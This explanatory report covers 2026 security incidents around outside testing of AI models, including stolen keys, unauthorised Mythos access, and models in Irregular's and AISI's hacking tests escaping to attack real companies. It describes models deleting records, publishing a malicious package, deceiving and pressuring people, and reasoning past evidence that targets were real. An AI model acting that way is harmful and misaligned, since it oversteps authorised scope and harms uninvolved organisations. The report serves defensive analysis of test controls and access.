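In March 2026, a researcher with no access to the two sensitive classes was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. The researcher had used AI to write a web application for controlling the agents, and intended people with the right Google login to be able to reach it from anywhere. But the code could "fail open", meaning that the application let everyone in when the login check stopped working. It was open to the whole internet for several days.

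METR suspects that the thief was searching newly registered websites for AI companies' keys. The thief asked one of the agents for its key and got it, then set up a way to return to the server. Over three weeks, the thief used about $600,000 worth of queries to public models.

Nobody noticed, partly because METR's evaluations often use enormous numbers of tokens. Its staff were also used to false alarms, because tests of unreleased models produce many errors that wrongly suggest heavy use. In addition, METR's dashboard didn't show every user when requests were hitting the rate limit.

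The developer had also given METR the credits for free, so METR did not have the warning a paying customer would get from an unexpected bill or a budget running out. METR had no way to set a spending limit on that kind of key either.

In Hurel and colleagues' terms, an accidental exposure led to a credential compromise. The login check failed first, but that failure mattered only because the researcher had put one of METR's keys on a personal server. METR's monitoring then did not detect the theft for weeks. A certificate such as METR's SOC 2 is unlikely to reveal a researcher's private server.

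The damage was limited to public models because the stolen key gave access to nothing else. If the researcher had stored a key from the third class in the same place, the thief could have used an unreleased model or one without its safeguards. METR doesn't say what the thief did with the public models, so the harm may go beyond the cost of the queries.

METR revoked the researcher's access, replaced the keys on the server and told the developer. Calif, METR's security consultancy, checked METR's findings and searched separately for signs of a wider break-in. METR then tightened its rules about putting keys or data on personal machines, set up a formal security review for applications that researchers want to make public, and added spending alerts to keys where it could.

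### A campaign and an exposed database

In early May 2026, someone warned METR that hackers were targeting it. The hackers seemed to be after money and may have wanted access to frontier models. METR saw them use AI agents heavily to search its public services for weaknesses. They also tried to log in with stolen passwords and sent deceptive messages to staff. METR switched off nearly all its public services, and its own access to sensitive data, until it understood the attack.

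Around the same time, METR made a mistake that could have helped them. Its public website, where visitors can read transcripts of AI agents at work, had a read-only endpoint that let outsiders query the site's database. The endpoint normally returned only published material, but a bug made unpublished results accessible too. Those results should all have come from public models, but the database also held some transcripts from the third class by accident.

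The attackers had tried this endpoint in passing. METR took it down during its first response to the campaign, then restored it a few days later without noticing the bug. An independent security researcher later found and reported the bug, and METR took the endpoint offline again and paid a reward.

METR found no sign that the attackers had discovered the bug or read any private data. To get the sensitive transcripts, they would have had to exploit the bug, then find and download the right files without causing an error message. METR considers this highly unlikely. The attackers also did not try the endpoint again after METR restored it.

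This conclusion depends on METR's records. METR has since extended its logging of database queries, so its logs from May may have had gaps. It also showed its account to several AI companies before publication and made minor wording changes. But it had little to gain from admitting that it restored a faulty endpoint during an attack, which makes the account more credible.

METR exposed the transcripts by accident, and only because two controls failed together. It had not properly limited what the endpoint could return, and it had put sensitive transcripts in a database meant for less sensitive ones. It now runs its public applications separately from its internal systems, so a fault in a public service shouldn't expose internal data. This separation protects sensitive transcripts only if staff store them in the internal systems.

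METR also hired a security lead and plans to hire a full-time security engineer. It shut down systems it no longer needed, made credentials expire sooner, and began monitoring for unusual use of API keys. These improvements are sensible, though a smaller tester might struggle to pay for them.

### The unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview

METR's attackers may have been looking for access to frontier models, and a different group had apparently already gained access to one. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in tests, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. Anthropic considered the model too dangerous for general release and instead offered it to launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to about 40 other organisations,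 so they could strengthen their defences.

Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos since the day of the announcement. Bloomberg relied on an unnamed source and documents, and saw screenshots and a live demonstration.

The forum's members search for information about unreleased models, according to extracts from the report on Slashdot. The source had permission to use some of Anthropic's models and evaluation software through contract work evaluating the company's models. The group guessed Mythos's online address from the pattern of addresses Anthropic had used for other models. The source said the group could also use many other unreleased Anthropic models.

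Anthropic said it was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access" to Mythos through a vendor's environment, meaning a computer system for one of its contractors. It said it had found no evidence that the activity had affected its core systems or spread beyond that environment. Anthropic didn't confirm in these statements who had used the model or how they had got in.

Anthropic also didn't say that the vendor tested models. Bloomberg knew which company had given its source permission to use the models, but withheld the name for security reasons. The source's contract work suggests testing of some kind, but "evaluating" a model can also mean grading its answers so that the developer can train it, which needn't involve trying to make it do harm.

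Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model* says that Anthropic's few outside vendors help with model development, and Techopedia's *Anthropic’s Locked-Down Mythos Model Hit by Access Claim* links the activity to an external development platform. Both descriptions could fit a tester or another kind of contractor. The incident is good evidence that giving contractors access to unreleased models is risky, but it doesn't show that an adversarial tester leaked one.

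### The breach at Mercor

According to Bloomberg's source, a data breach at Mercor, a startup that supplies training data to AI developers, had exposed the pattern of Anthropic's addresses. Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that Mercor had confirmed the breach by 2 April. Bloomberg did not identify Mercor as the vendor whose environment the group used.

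The breach began with software that Mercor used but had not written. LiteLLM is an open-source program for sending requests to different companies' models. The Record reported that someone had put malicious code into published versions of it, perhaps by taking over the account of a person who could publish them. TechInformed, citing the monitoring company Datadog, traces the campaign to a compromise on 19 March of Trivy, a tool that developers use to find security flaws. The attackers reached LiteLLM five days later.

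It isn't clear how much the attackers took from Mercor. A hacking gang called Lapsus$ claimed to have hundreds of gigabytes of Mercor's data, and shared samples that seemed to include workplace messages and videos of contractors talking to the company's AI systems. Mercor declined to say whether these claims were connected to the breach, or whether anyone had accessed its customers' data.

The incident probably began with compromised credentials for a software publisher's account, not a tester's. Mercor's checks on outside software then failed to stop the malicious code. For Anthropic, the known consequence was the exposure of a naming pattern, which seems almost harmless by itself. Hurel and colleagues list a model's name among the details that testers get even at the lowest level of access.

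### How the group could get in

Knowing where a model is should not be enough to use it. If Bloomberg's account is right, some system let the group use Mythos through a permission that the source held for other work. That would be a failure of least privilege, the principle that each person should have only the access their task requires. The Next Web attributes the failure to a gap between Anthropic's controls on its own systems and the vendor's controls. But the reports don't establish which company should have blocked the request.

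In Hurel and colleagues' scheme, this incident comes closest to credential compromise, which includes insiders misusing their access. A member of the group already had a valid way in, so nobody had to steal a password. If that person's contract had ended, the incident would also count as access persistence.

The known harm was limited. The source said the group wanted to play with new models and had used Mythos for tasks such as building simple websites, partly to avoid detection. A live demonstration can show that people have access to a model, but not everything they have done with it. The group queried the model, and none of the reports suggests that the group copied the weights.

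Anthropic may not have known about the group until Bloomberg asked. Its statement mentions only "a report". According to *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the group still had access when Bloomberg published its article. That would mean the group had used the model for two weeks without Anthropic stopping it.

Anthropic itself had also exposed details of Mythos. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that Fortune first learned of the model from a database Anthropic had left open to the public. David Lindner, security chief at the software company Contrast Security, told Fortune that a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access.

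The arithmetic supports Lindner up to a point. If 2,000 people have access, and each has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 86%. Lindner went further and said that China must already have the model, but gave no direct evidence. According to Bloomberg, the group got in through a contractor rather than a partner company, so a shorter list of partners would not have kept the group out.

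## What happened when vendor-run tests reached real companies?

In 2026, several models broke into real companies' systems on their own during hacking tests that the vendor Irregular ran for the models' developers. The models had instructions to attack a made-up company, but an internet connection that should have been closed let them attack real ones. These cases involved no stolen keys or leaked models, yet the models did more harm than the group that used Claude Mythos Preview without permission, which apparently did little harm with it.

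### A pretend network with a real connection

Irregular's exercises were capture-the-flag tests, a hacking-contest format that AISI also uses, in which the model has to find a hidden "flag". The tester doesn't prescribe a method, so a model that fails one way can try another, sometimes for many hours. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), its models kept their safety training but ran without the filters and monitoring that normally guard the public versions against misuse.

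These tests are safe only while the model can't reach anything real. Anthropic told its models in the prompt that they were in a simulation and had no internet access, but the test machines were online. When their search led them outside the simulated network, the models mostly treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise.

Anthropic blames a "misunderstanding" with Irregular in one passage and a "misconfiguration" in another. A misconfiguration means that the machine didn't work as anyone intended, whereas a misunderstanding suggests that the two companies intended different things. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, cites an unnamed source who described a misunderstanding in which the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards for tests that typically have internet access. Irregular maintains that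 the internet access was unintentional. It may have meant to allow some controlled access while Anthropic expected none, but the published accounts don't settle this.

### Anthropic's four incidents

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a sealed test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic began the search on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. By 24 July it had identified three incidents. It notified Irregular and the three affected organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July.

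Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which its model, Claude, could have reached the internet. Six of them led to break-ins at three organisations, with four at the same one. Anthropic could at first contact only two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

Claude Opus 4.7 did the most serious damage. Irregular had given the fictional target a name that matched a real website's address. In four runs the model had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company online and broke in. It took login details and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. Anthropic later added that the model had deleted records. In all four runs the model eventually noted in its written reasoning that the system was real, but this never led it to stop.

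Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, so that the fictional company's machines would install it. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security firms that scan new packages for malware. One firm's system leaked its login details, which the model used to get into the firm's database.

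An unnamed research model lost its target partway through the exercise when the environment automatically shut down the target machine after 24 hours. The model looked for the flag elsewhere, scanned about 9,000 possible targets, and broke into systems unrelated to the test. It stopped when it recognised a real company's name.

In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, which had agreed to investigate independently, Anthropic found a set that the July review had missed. The set contained a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January after it was unable to abort its task. That brought the total to seven runs. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking, and had Claude examine the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. Anthropic found the same four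 incidents and no others as severe.

Irregular had built all four exercises, so its environments had been letting models onto the open internet since at least January. Neither company noticed until July.

### OpenAI, Meta and Google

Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July that OpenAI's models had been involved too, and OpenAI (2026) disclosed this on 4 August. The incident closely resembled the one involving Opus 4.7. OpenAI's models were also told in their prompt that they were offline, and the fictional target's name again matched a real domain. A model exploited a basic flaw in the real website, then found credentials and used them to operate the site.

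Meta confirmed the next day that its Muse Spark model had broken into another company. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold, 2026) quotes Irregular as calling this "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed. A source quoted in Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* said the model also changed the company's internal systems. Meta promised a full retrospective.

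On 18 September Google confirmed that Gemini had broken into three companies in May, during a test also run by Irregular. Irregular told Sabin that the same security issues were responsible. The fictional company in Google's test also shared its name with a real one. In one case Gemini guessed passwords, and in the other two it used credentials left in a public repository.

Irregular told Google about the break-ins in late July, but Google kept them private until The Wall Street Journal asked. *Google Gemini hacked three companies in first known AI 'breakout'* (Senjo, 2026) reports that Google justified this by saying the model had done no damage and had withdrawn each time it detected its mistake, and by comparing the episode to a bug bounty. The comparison is weak because a company that runs a bug bounty invites people to look for flaws, and these three companies had not. Google did contact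 them, but other developers and testers could have learned from the cases seven weeks earlier if Google had disclosed them then.

### Where the accounts differ

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published in August, traces the problem to a single test scenario and describes all the developers' disclosures as one underlying issue rather than separate incidents. But Anthropic counted three incidents in July, each from a different scenario.

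Anthropic and Irregular agree if the "issue" is the unintended internet access, but they disagree on the number of scenarios. Irregular describes one exercise in detail, in which the model helps a malicious employee of a medium-sized company reach a database. This matches the Opus 4.7 incident, which Irregular acknowledges is its main subject. Irregular doesn't mention the PyPI package or the target machine that shut down, so a single scenario can't account for everything Anthropic reported.

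The models also reached the internet by different routes. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 got online with credentials it found during the exercise, and the research model went through its target machines. Opus 4.7's environment had a direct connection. Closing one route would not necessarily have closed the others.

The companies' descriptions of the instructions are easier to reconcile. Irregular says that it gave models the target's name and internal addresses, and that models attacked the real domain "despite receiving no such instructions". Anthropic says that none of its prompts set limits on where to look. Both can be true, because telling a model where the target is doesn't forbid it to search elsewhere. A human contractor would probably infer that limit, but a model may not if it can't reach the address it was given and has no list of forbidden systems.

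Irregular's account is also incomplete about Google. It mentions attacks on one domain and on one website with a similar name, but Google acknowledged three affected companies. Irregular wrote that it had waited for "all relevant customers" to comment publicly, but Google didn't comment until September. Irregular must have either left Google out of that group or published too early.

### Deadlines, rare events and noisy logs

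Irregular offers several explanations for missing the problem. It typically has 48 to 72 hours for a round of tests, which involves at least thousands of simulations on several models. That leaves little time to read transcripts, and developers share the responsibility if their release schedules set those deadlines. But the deadlines explain only part of the failure, because Irregular had already chosen the fictional name when it designed the exercise. Its check missed the real domain because few people knew of it, and the connection then stayed open through months of tests for several customers.

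Irregular also says that the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. Anthropic's July figures give a lower rate, six in 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500, although its total wasn't limited to Irregular's exercises. Either rate sounds reassuring for a single run. But testers do so many runs that they should expect such events. If each run has the same independent chance p of a break-in, the chance of at least one in n runs is:

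1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Number of runs | Chance of a break-in at 1 in 10,000 | Chance of a break-in at 1 in 23,500 |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 39% | 19% |
| 50,000 | 99% | 88% |
| 141,006 | Over 99.9% | 99.8% |

Ten rounds of 5,000 runs would therefore make a break-in very likely at either rate. But the runs aren't independent, because a badly designed exercise is dangerous every time someone repeats it. Four of Anthropic's six runs came from the exercise with the unlucky name, and an average over all simulations hides this concentration. If a faulty exercise has a 1% chance of causing a break-in each time, 300 repetitions give a 95% chance of at least one.

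Irregular's other difficulty was that its logs were full of attacks the models were supposed to make. Suppose a monitor catches every real break-in but also wrongly flags 2% of normal runs. In 10,000 runs with one real break-in, it will raise about 200 false alarms, and staff will have to check all the alerts to find the real break-in. The break-ins also tended to come late in a run, often after hundreds of steps.

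This is a good reason not to rely on a monitor that looks for hacking, but a weaker excuse for missing the internet access. In an environment that should be sealed, any connection to a public address is suspicious, whether or not the model is attacking something. Once Anthropic searched for internet access, it identified its first three incidents within about a day. It acknowledges that both companies could have checked the connections before the tests and watched the logs during them.

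CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* reports that some security specialists criticised the companies for designing their test environments poorly. It also reports Irregular's argument that realistic tests sometimes need controlled internet access because real attackers use the internet. That argument has merit, but it supports only access that someone has deliberately granted and limited, and the developers had written in their prompts that there was no internet access.

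### One vendor, several developers

Irregular served four of the largest AI developers, so one faulty environment affected them all and repeatedly exposed the same outside company. Irregular says that different models attacked the real domain in its exercise and that the incident involved several customers. Adding up the victims each developer disclosed could therefore count the same company more than once.

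Irregular found no evidence that anyone had breached its customers' systems or leaked their data. The companies harmed had no contract with Irregular or the developers and no way to know that a test was running. A developer that vets a vendor only for its ability to protect the developer's own secrets would miss this risk.

One advantage of sharing a vendor was that, after Anthropic reported the problem, Irregular could check its other customers' tests and fix the environment for everyone. If each developer had used a different vendor with a similar fault, each might have had to find it separately.

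Irregular, the vendor, was the only organisation that could see the whole pattern, and it owed confidentiality to every customer. On 7 August, Martin (2026) reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that Irregular had declined to say whether other clients were affected. Google's cases were still private at the time. Irregular says it delayed its own account out of respect for its customers' disclosure processes, which is reasonable commercial conduct but left the public with an incomplete count.

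A failure at a shared vendor can also interrupt safety testing across the industry. Irregular paused the affected tests, and Anthropic paused all outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models. Developers could rely less on any one vendor by using several, though each new vendor would need access to sensitive models.

### AISI had the same problem

AISI, which has no customers, had its own incident that July. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it ran a hacking challenge 122 times, using seven models and two simulated networks. It deliberately gave the models internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and it switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse.

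In ten runs, models took 19 actions against real people or organisations without AISI's authorisation. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quotes researchers who traced the actions to "a few connected behaviors", so they were not 19 separate attacks.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It invented people to vouch for the code and pressured the project's maintainer, who rejected the code. It also sent deceptive messages to real people. According to extracts from AISI's technical report quoted by Willison (2026) in *20 posts tagged "accidental-cyberattacks"*, a suspicious member of the public ran the code in an isolated environment, and the model briefly gained access to that environment. AISI found no resulting real-world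 harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

Agents also used what agents in other runs had left online. One agent posted public offers to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that another developer's model had left in public. A tester who runs several developers' models with open internet access can therefore create interactions that no developer would see when testing alone.

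AISI's security staff noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the activity began, and contained it within about an hour. AISI published its report a week later. The problem was discovered much faster than Irregular's, but AISI was lucky that its general security monitoring picked up the traffic, because it had no monitor designed to watch the test itself.

Checking whether the test environment was sealed would have caught Irregular's mistake, but it would not have been enough for AISI, which already knew that its models were online. AISI had accepted that risk with earlier models and, by its own account, did not reconsider the decision quickly enough as models improved. It paused its riskiest tests and, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), was able to resume most of its work at the end of September.

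AISI's figures also suggest that Irregular's low rate may not apply elsewhere. Nine of AISI's 43 runs with Mythos 5, about one in five, included an unauthorised action. The task was unusually hard, and errors in some prompts made it appear impossible to solve within the rules. Such behaviour may not be rare when a capable model has a difficult task and an open connection.

### Was it the environment or the model?

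Anthropic's explanation changed substantially between July and September. In July it considered the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (The harness is the software around a model that lets it use tools.) Anthropic had told the models they were offline, so it was arguably reasonable for them to mistake real systems for simulated ones. Anthropic was also encouraged that the most recent of the three models had stopped.

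By 31 August, Anthropic had identified two faults in the models, in addition to the operational failure (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). It found motivated reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence so that it can carry on, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In September, Anthropic withdrew its July claim about what the models had believed, conceding that it had relied too heavily on what they wrote in their reasoning.

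The evidence for this change is strongest for Mythos 5, which could recognise the signs of a real system but rarely did so while pursuing its task. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the PyPI run by itself, and the copies judged that 79% of the pieces probably came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly reached that conclusion at only about 1% of its steps.

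Anthropic also restarted the run from the point where the model was about to commit to publishing the package, and strengthened the signs that the internet was real. The model then wrote that its target might be real in about 88% of reruns, up from about 11%. But the model still took actions outside the exercise in about 45% of reruns, roughly as often as before. Only a direct statement that the site was on the public internet kept it from publishing the package there every time.

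The research model's decision to stop was less reassuring than it first seemed. When Anthropic reran the end of that exercise, the model stopped within ten steps only 5.5% of the time. Anthropic acknowledges that the original result may have been luck, although a model with a small chance of stopping at each step might still stop eventually.

Other experiments support the operational explanation. When the last thing Mythos 5 read was a reminder of which systems were in scope, it stopped immediately in 90% of reruns. Anthropic also let the research model end the task if the environment was broken, and the model always did so within four steps of discovering that its target was gone. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when the transcript contained clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Clearer instructions might therefore have prevented some of the harm, even with the connection open.

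Anthropic still believes that none of its four incidents would have happened in a properly isolated environment. That would make the open connection a necessary cause, but it wouldn't explain why models behaved differently once online. Google says that Gemini withdrew when it recognised real companies, whereas Opus 4.7 carried on. AISI's incident is further evidence against the idea that operational mistakes alone explain the models' behaviour. AISI gave Mythos 5 internet access on purpose, so a false claim that it was offline can hardly explain what it did.

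Irregular argues that the attacks on the poorly protected domain reveal nothing notable about any particular model. This is fair as a judgement of hacking skill, since the attacks were basic, but less convincing as a judgement of behaviour. In Anthropic's simulated version of the PyPI exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. A large caveat is that the newer models did harm only after stating, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated.

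### What Anthropic now requires of testers

Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now requires outside organisations to follow a set of practices when they test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. Each practice addresses at least one of the summer's failures. Anthropic says it also follows these practices internally.

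| Required practice | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|
| Run tests in a hardened environment with no internet access by default, keep API keys outside it, and verify the setup before every test | Irregular's environments were online without either company realising it |
| If a test needs the internet, agree with Anthropic whether the tester can reliably detect and halt actions outside the permitted scope | AISI gave models open access without controls designed for the test |
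| Have the model look for ways out of the environment beforehand, under close supervision | Models found routes that people had overlooked, and OpenAI's models escaped through an unknown software flaw |
| Confirm that the task is solvable | The research model's target shut down, and some of AISI's prompts made the task appear impossible within the rules |
| State what is in and out of scope, as an instruction such as "You should not access the internet" | Anthropic's prompts made a false claim about access and set no limits on the search |
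| Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic in real time, and end any run that breaks the rules | Irregular's incidents went unnoticed for months, and AISI's for three days |

A simple but useful change is to tell the model "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access." The new wording still applies if someone gives the model access by mistake, while the old wording becomes false, and a model that finds itself online may then conclude that the internet is fake. Penetration testers set similar limits in their rules of engagement, the written agreement on what they may attack.

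Some of the practices may need to go further. A check before the run would not have caught a target machine that shut down 24 hours later, and Anthropic's runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours. An instruction in the opening prompt may also become less effective as the run continues. In the reruns with Mythos 5, the reminder's success rate fell from 90% to 40% when Anthropic inserted it three steps earlier. Those reminders came after the model had started down a harmful path, so a clear rule from the beginning might work better.

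Monitoring has a similar weakness if it depends on the model's words. Anthropic found that one of its new monitors, which reads models' reasoning afterwards, would have missed the PyPI incident because it relied on the model's reasoning that nothing was real. Its live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught this kind of behaviour in tests. Testers who also watch network traffic get evidence that the model's explanations can't distort.

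Anthropic's list leaves out two useful requirements. The first is that testers let a model abandon a broken task. The research model took that option in every rerun from the point where it lost its target, and in 40% of reruns from a later point. The second is that testers check fictional names against real ones. Irregular plans to do this before each run, because someone can register a matching domain after the exercise is written.

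The list also covers little of what testers owe other people after a failure. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA issued in October 2026, includes coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. The guidance is voluntary, so a developer could still say nothing in public until a journalist asks, as Google did.

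## How can a developer give access without giving the model away?

The practices Anthropic now requires of testers mainly protect outsiders from the model. Developers also have to protect the model from dishonest testers and from thieves who take over an honest tester's account. They usually do this through structured access, which lets people use or study a model through controlled channels without getting a copy.

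### Sharing the tool but not the file

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) named the approach of letting people use a model without giving them its file. The paper appeared when AI researchers were debating which models and code to publish. Once a developer publishes the file, people can copy it, and the developer can't take it back or control who passes it on. The developer also can't publish just enough to allow only the good uses. Microsoft researchers tried something like this with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were often offensive. They released the model but held back the last piece of code needed to produce text. Some people then couldn't use the model at all, while others found substitute code online and could use it fully.

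A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can decide who logs in and for what purpose, watch what they do, and withdraw an ability that turns out to be dangerous. Shevlane calls these use controls, and compares them to a keycard that opens only certain rooms. The developer also has to stop users from altering or copying the model, because anyone with a copy can remove the use controls.

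Some testers complicate this scheme because they need a model that does things ordinary users aren't allowed to ask for. In a reduced-safeguard model, the developer has deliberately removed some of the use controls, so the limits on who can reach it and what they can take away matter more.

### What researchers asked for

For *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) reviewed 66 papers on AI safety and interviewed 12 researchers to find out what a service for researchers should offer. In 32 of the papers, the researchers or their organisation had built the model they studied. This was true of only one of the 18 academic papers. Seven interviewees, all mainly academics, said that access often determined which projects they took on.

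People who evaluated models' behaviour could do much of their work with prompts and answers, while people who studied how models work internally wanted access to almost everything. Eight interviewees complained about missing information, sometimes as basic as which model they were querying. A sentence of documentation would have kept one researcher from publishing an explanation of a model's odd behaviour that assumed a kind of training the model had never had.

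Bucknall and Trager recommend a "research API" that adds five things to ordinary querying:

- information about the model and its training
- token probabilities, with control over how the model picks tokens
- versions that stay available and don't change
- fine-tuning
- families of related models that differ in one respect, such as size

They left out reading or changing a model's internals, which they considered too sensitive while the methods that use them were immature. They expected this to change if the methods improved, and Charnock and colleagues' top access level now includes activations and gradients. Twelve interviews from 2023 are limited evidence of what testers need today, but the requests for stable versions and better documentation are still relevant because testers still complain about both.

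### Four arrangements

A tiered API is the simplest arrangement. Every tester sends text over the network and gets text back, but the account's tier determines which models the tester can use. The tester can work from its own office with its own tools. It can't take the weights, though it can keep all the answers and might use them to train an imitation. The developer can see all the queries, so it may notice someone harvesting answers. The tester can't run any test that depends on the model's internals. Testing may also take longer, because a rate limit low enough to prevent copying can be too low for thorough testing.

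A research API also returns selected model internals, but the developer doesn't always have to reveal the raw numbers. Bucknall and Trager point out that a tester can train a probe on activations without seeing their exact values, or switch off part of a model without knowing what that part contained. The developer's server does the calculation and sends back the result. One of their interviewees thought researchers could map where a model handles a piece of information without learning the numbers, but another thought such a service would inevitably disclose a lot about the model's design. Unrestricted access to activations is riskier because it lets someone work out the approximate weights. A research API limits test quality mainly because testers can run only the experiments the developer has built functions for, and building those functions takes the developer's engineers time.

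In a developer-hosted workspace, testers run their own programs on the developer's machines, where the model is hosted. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (GPAI means general-purpose AI), call this "de facto white-box" access, because testers can run any process on the model but can't copy it. OpenMined, which builds privacy software, has proposed a version in which testers write and debug their code on a mock model before it runs remotely on the real one.

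A program that can read the weights could also hide them in its results, so the developer has to restrict what leaves the workspace. If the weights take up one terabyte and the developer allows 100 megabytes of exports a day, smuggling out the weights would take about 27 years. The limit also restricts honest testers. If the model has 100 layers, each producing 10,000 activations per token at two bytes apiece, then every token generates two megabytes. A tester could export the activations for only 50 tokens a day, so it would have to do its analysis inside the workspace and export only the conclusions. The limit does little to protect small secrets such as a system prompt, which fits in a few kilobytes, and someone would have to read the exported files to catch it. Working inside the workspace also lets the developer read the tester's code and requires the tester to use unfamiliar tools.

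On a supervised visit, testers work at the developer's site, where they can also read documents that the developer won't send out and question the staff who wrote them. Developer staff can watch throughout, and the testers leave with only what they remember and the notes the developer has cleared. Tlaie and Farrell consider visits the most secure format but "currently unfeasible", since no international body has the authority to inspect AI developers and governments may suspect foreign inspectors of spying. These are good reasons not to expect compulsory international inspections soon, but they apply less when a company invites a tester it has chosen, and Tlaie and Farrell think voluntary visits could start now. Visits take a lot of staff time and travel, and automated tests that take weeks won't fit into a few days on site. Embedded evaluators stay much longer, so they have time for such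 tests.

A developer can combine these arrangements. Most safeguard tests need only an API with a few extra outputs. A tester who wants to study activations could use a workspace for that part, and a short visit may be enough to read the documents.

### Controls, and who is responsible for them

Tlaie and Farrell rate threats to remote testing on two five-point scales, one for how capable the attacker must be and one for how far the threat depends on deliberate intent. Both scales run from a key that someone accidentally posts in public, which anyone who finds it can use, to a government that breaks in to steal the weights. Everyday controls are cheap and familiar, and they work best against threats near the bottom of the scales. They would slow a determined state but probably not stop it.

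Hurel and colleagues list controls for all of their risks except model manipulation, and assign each control either to the developer or to both sides jointly. They make contracts and nearly all procedures joint responsibilities, but give every technical control to the developer alone. That makes sense for features of the developer's own service, such as keys that expire automatically, but less sense for stolen credentials and accidental exposure, where the weak point may be the tester's computers. For example, a thief got METR's key from a private server with a faulty login check that no developer could have repaired. Hurel and colleagues partly cover this gap by recommending a joint security standard and an assessment of the tester's security before access begins.

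A joint control is likely to fail if each side assumes the other is handling it. One workable way to divide the work, drawing on both papers, is to give each side a specific task.

| Control | Main risks it reduces | Developer's part | Tester's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named accounts | Credential compromise | Give each person a separate login and only the permissions the task needs | Say who needs access, and forbid sharing |
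| Short-lived keys | Credential compromise, access persistence | Make keys expire automatically | Store keys safely and off personal machines |
| Rate and spending limits | Model theft, costly use of a stolen key | Set the limits and send alerts | Estimate its needs honestly and watch its usage |
| Network isolation | Model theft, accidental exposure | Separate the test service from other systems and restrict exports | Keep test machines and transcripts off open networks |
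| Logging | Model theft, credential compromise | Look for unusual queries and logins | Keep its own records and report anything it can't explain |
| Data deletion | Accidental exposure | Delete the tester's prompts on the agreed date | Delete transcripts and documents on the agreed date |
| Prompt revocation | Access persistence | Close accounts at once when asked, and at the end of the test | Report departures and suspected thefts immediately |

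Named accounts, unlike a shared password, let the developer see who sent a query and cut off one person without cutting off the whole team. Hurel and colleagues don't list spending limits, but a spending limit would have capped the losses from METR's stolen key.

Deletion can conflict with logging. Anthropic found its January 2026 break-in seven months later only because the transcripts still existed. A sensible compromise is to delete the dangerous text fairly soon but keep a record of accounts, times and network addresses for longer. That record would show that a test machine had contacted a real company, though not why.

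### A two-week test, secret by secret

Suppose a tester has two weeks to find out whether a new model's safeguards will stop people from getting help with cyberattacks. The tester asks for token probabilities, which show how close a refusal came to failing. If an attack raises the probability that the answer begins with "Sure" from 0.01% to 5%, the attack is worth developing even though the model will still usually refuse. The tester also asks for a version of the model with reduced safeguards, to learn whether the answers the safeguards block would help a criminal.

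The developer could provide both output probabilities and reduced safeguards through one key, but anyone who stole that key would get both. The principle of least privilege, which gives each person only the access they need, suggests separate keys. One key would open the version with full safeguards, which returns text and probabilities, and the other would open the reduced-safeguard version, which returns only text. Two of the four researchers running the test need the reduced-safeguard version, so only they would get the second key.

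| Secret | Who holds it | When it expires | What a thief could do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key to the model with full safeguards | Each of the four researchers has one | After 24 hours | Use an unreleased model and collect answers and probabilities for an imitation |
| Key to the reduced-safeguard model | Each of two researchers has one | After 8 hours | Get help with cyberattacks that the public version would refuse |
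| Login for requesting new keys | Each researcher, with a physical security device | Day 14 | Little without the device; with it, request new keys until someone closes the account |
| Endpoint addresses | The whole team | The developer retires them on day 14 | Guess the addresses of other unreleased models |
| Description of the filters | Two researchers, in a read-only viewer | The viewer closes on day 14, but readers will remember some of it | Design attacks that avoid the filters |
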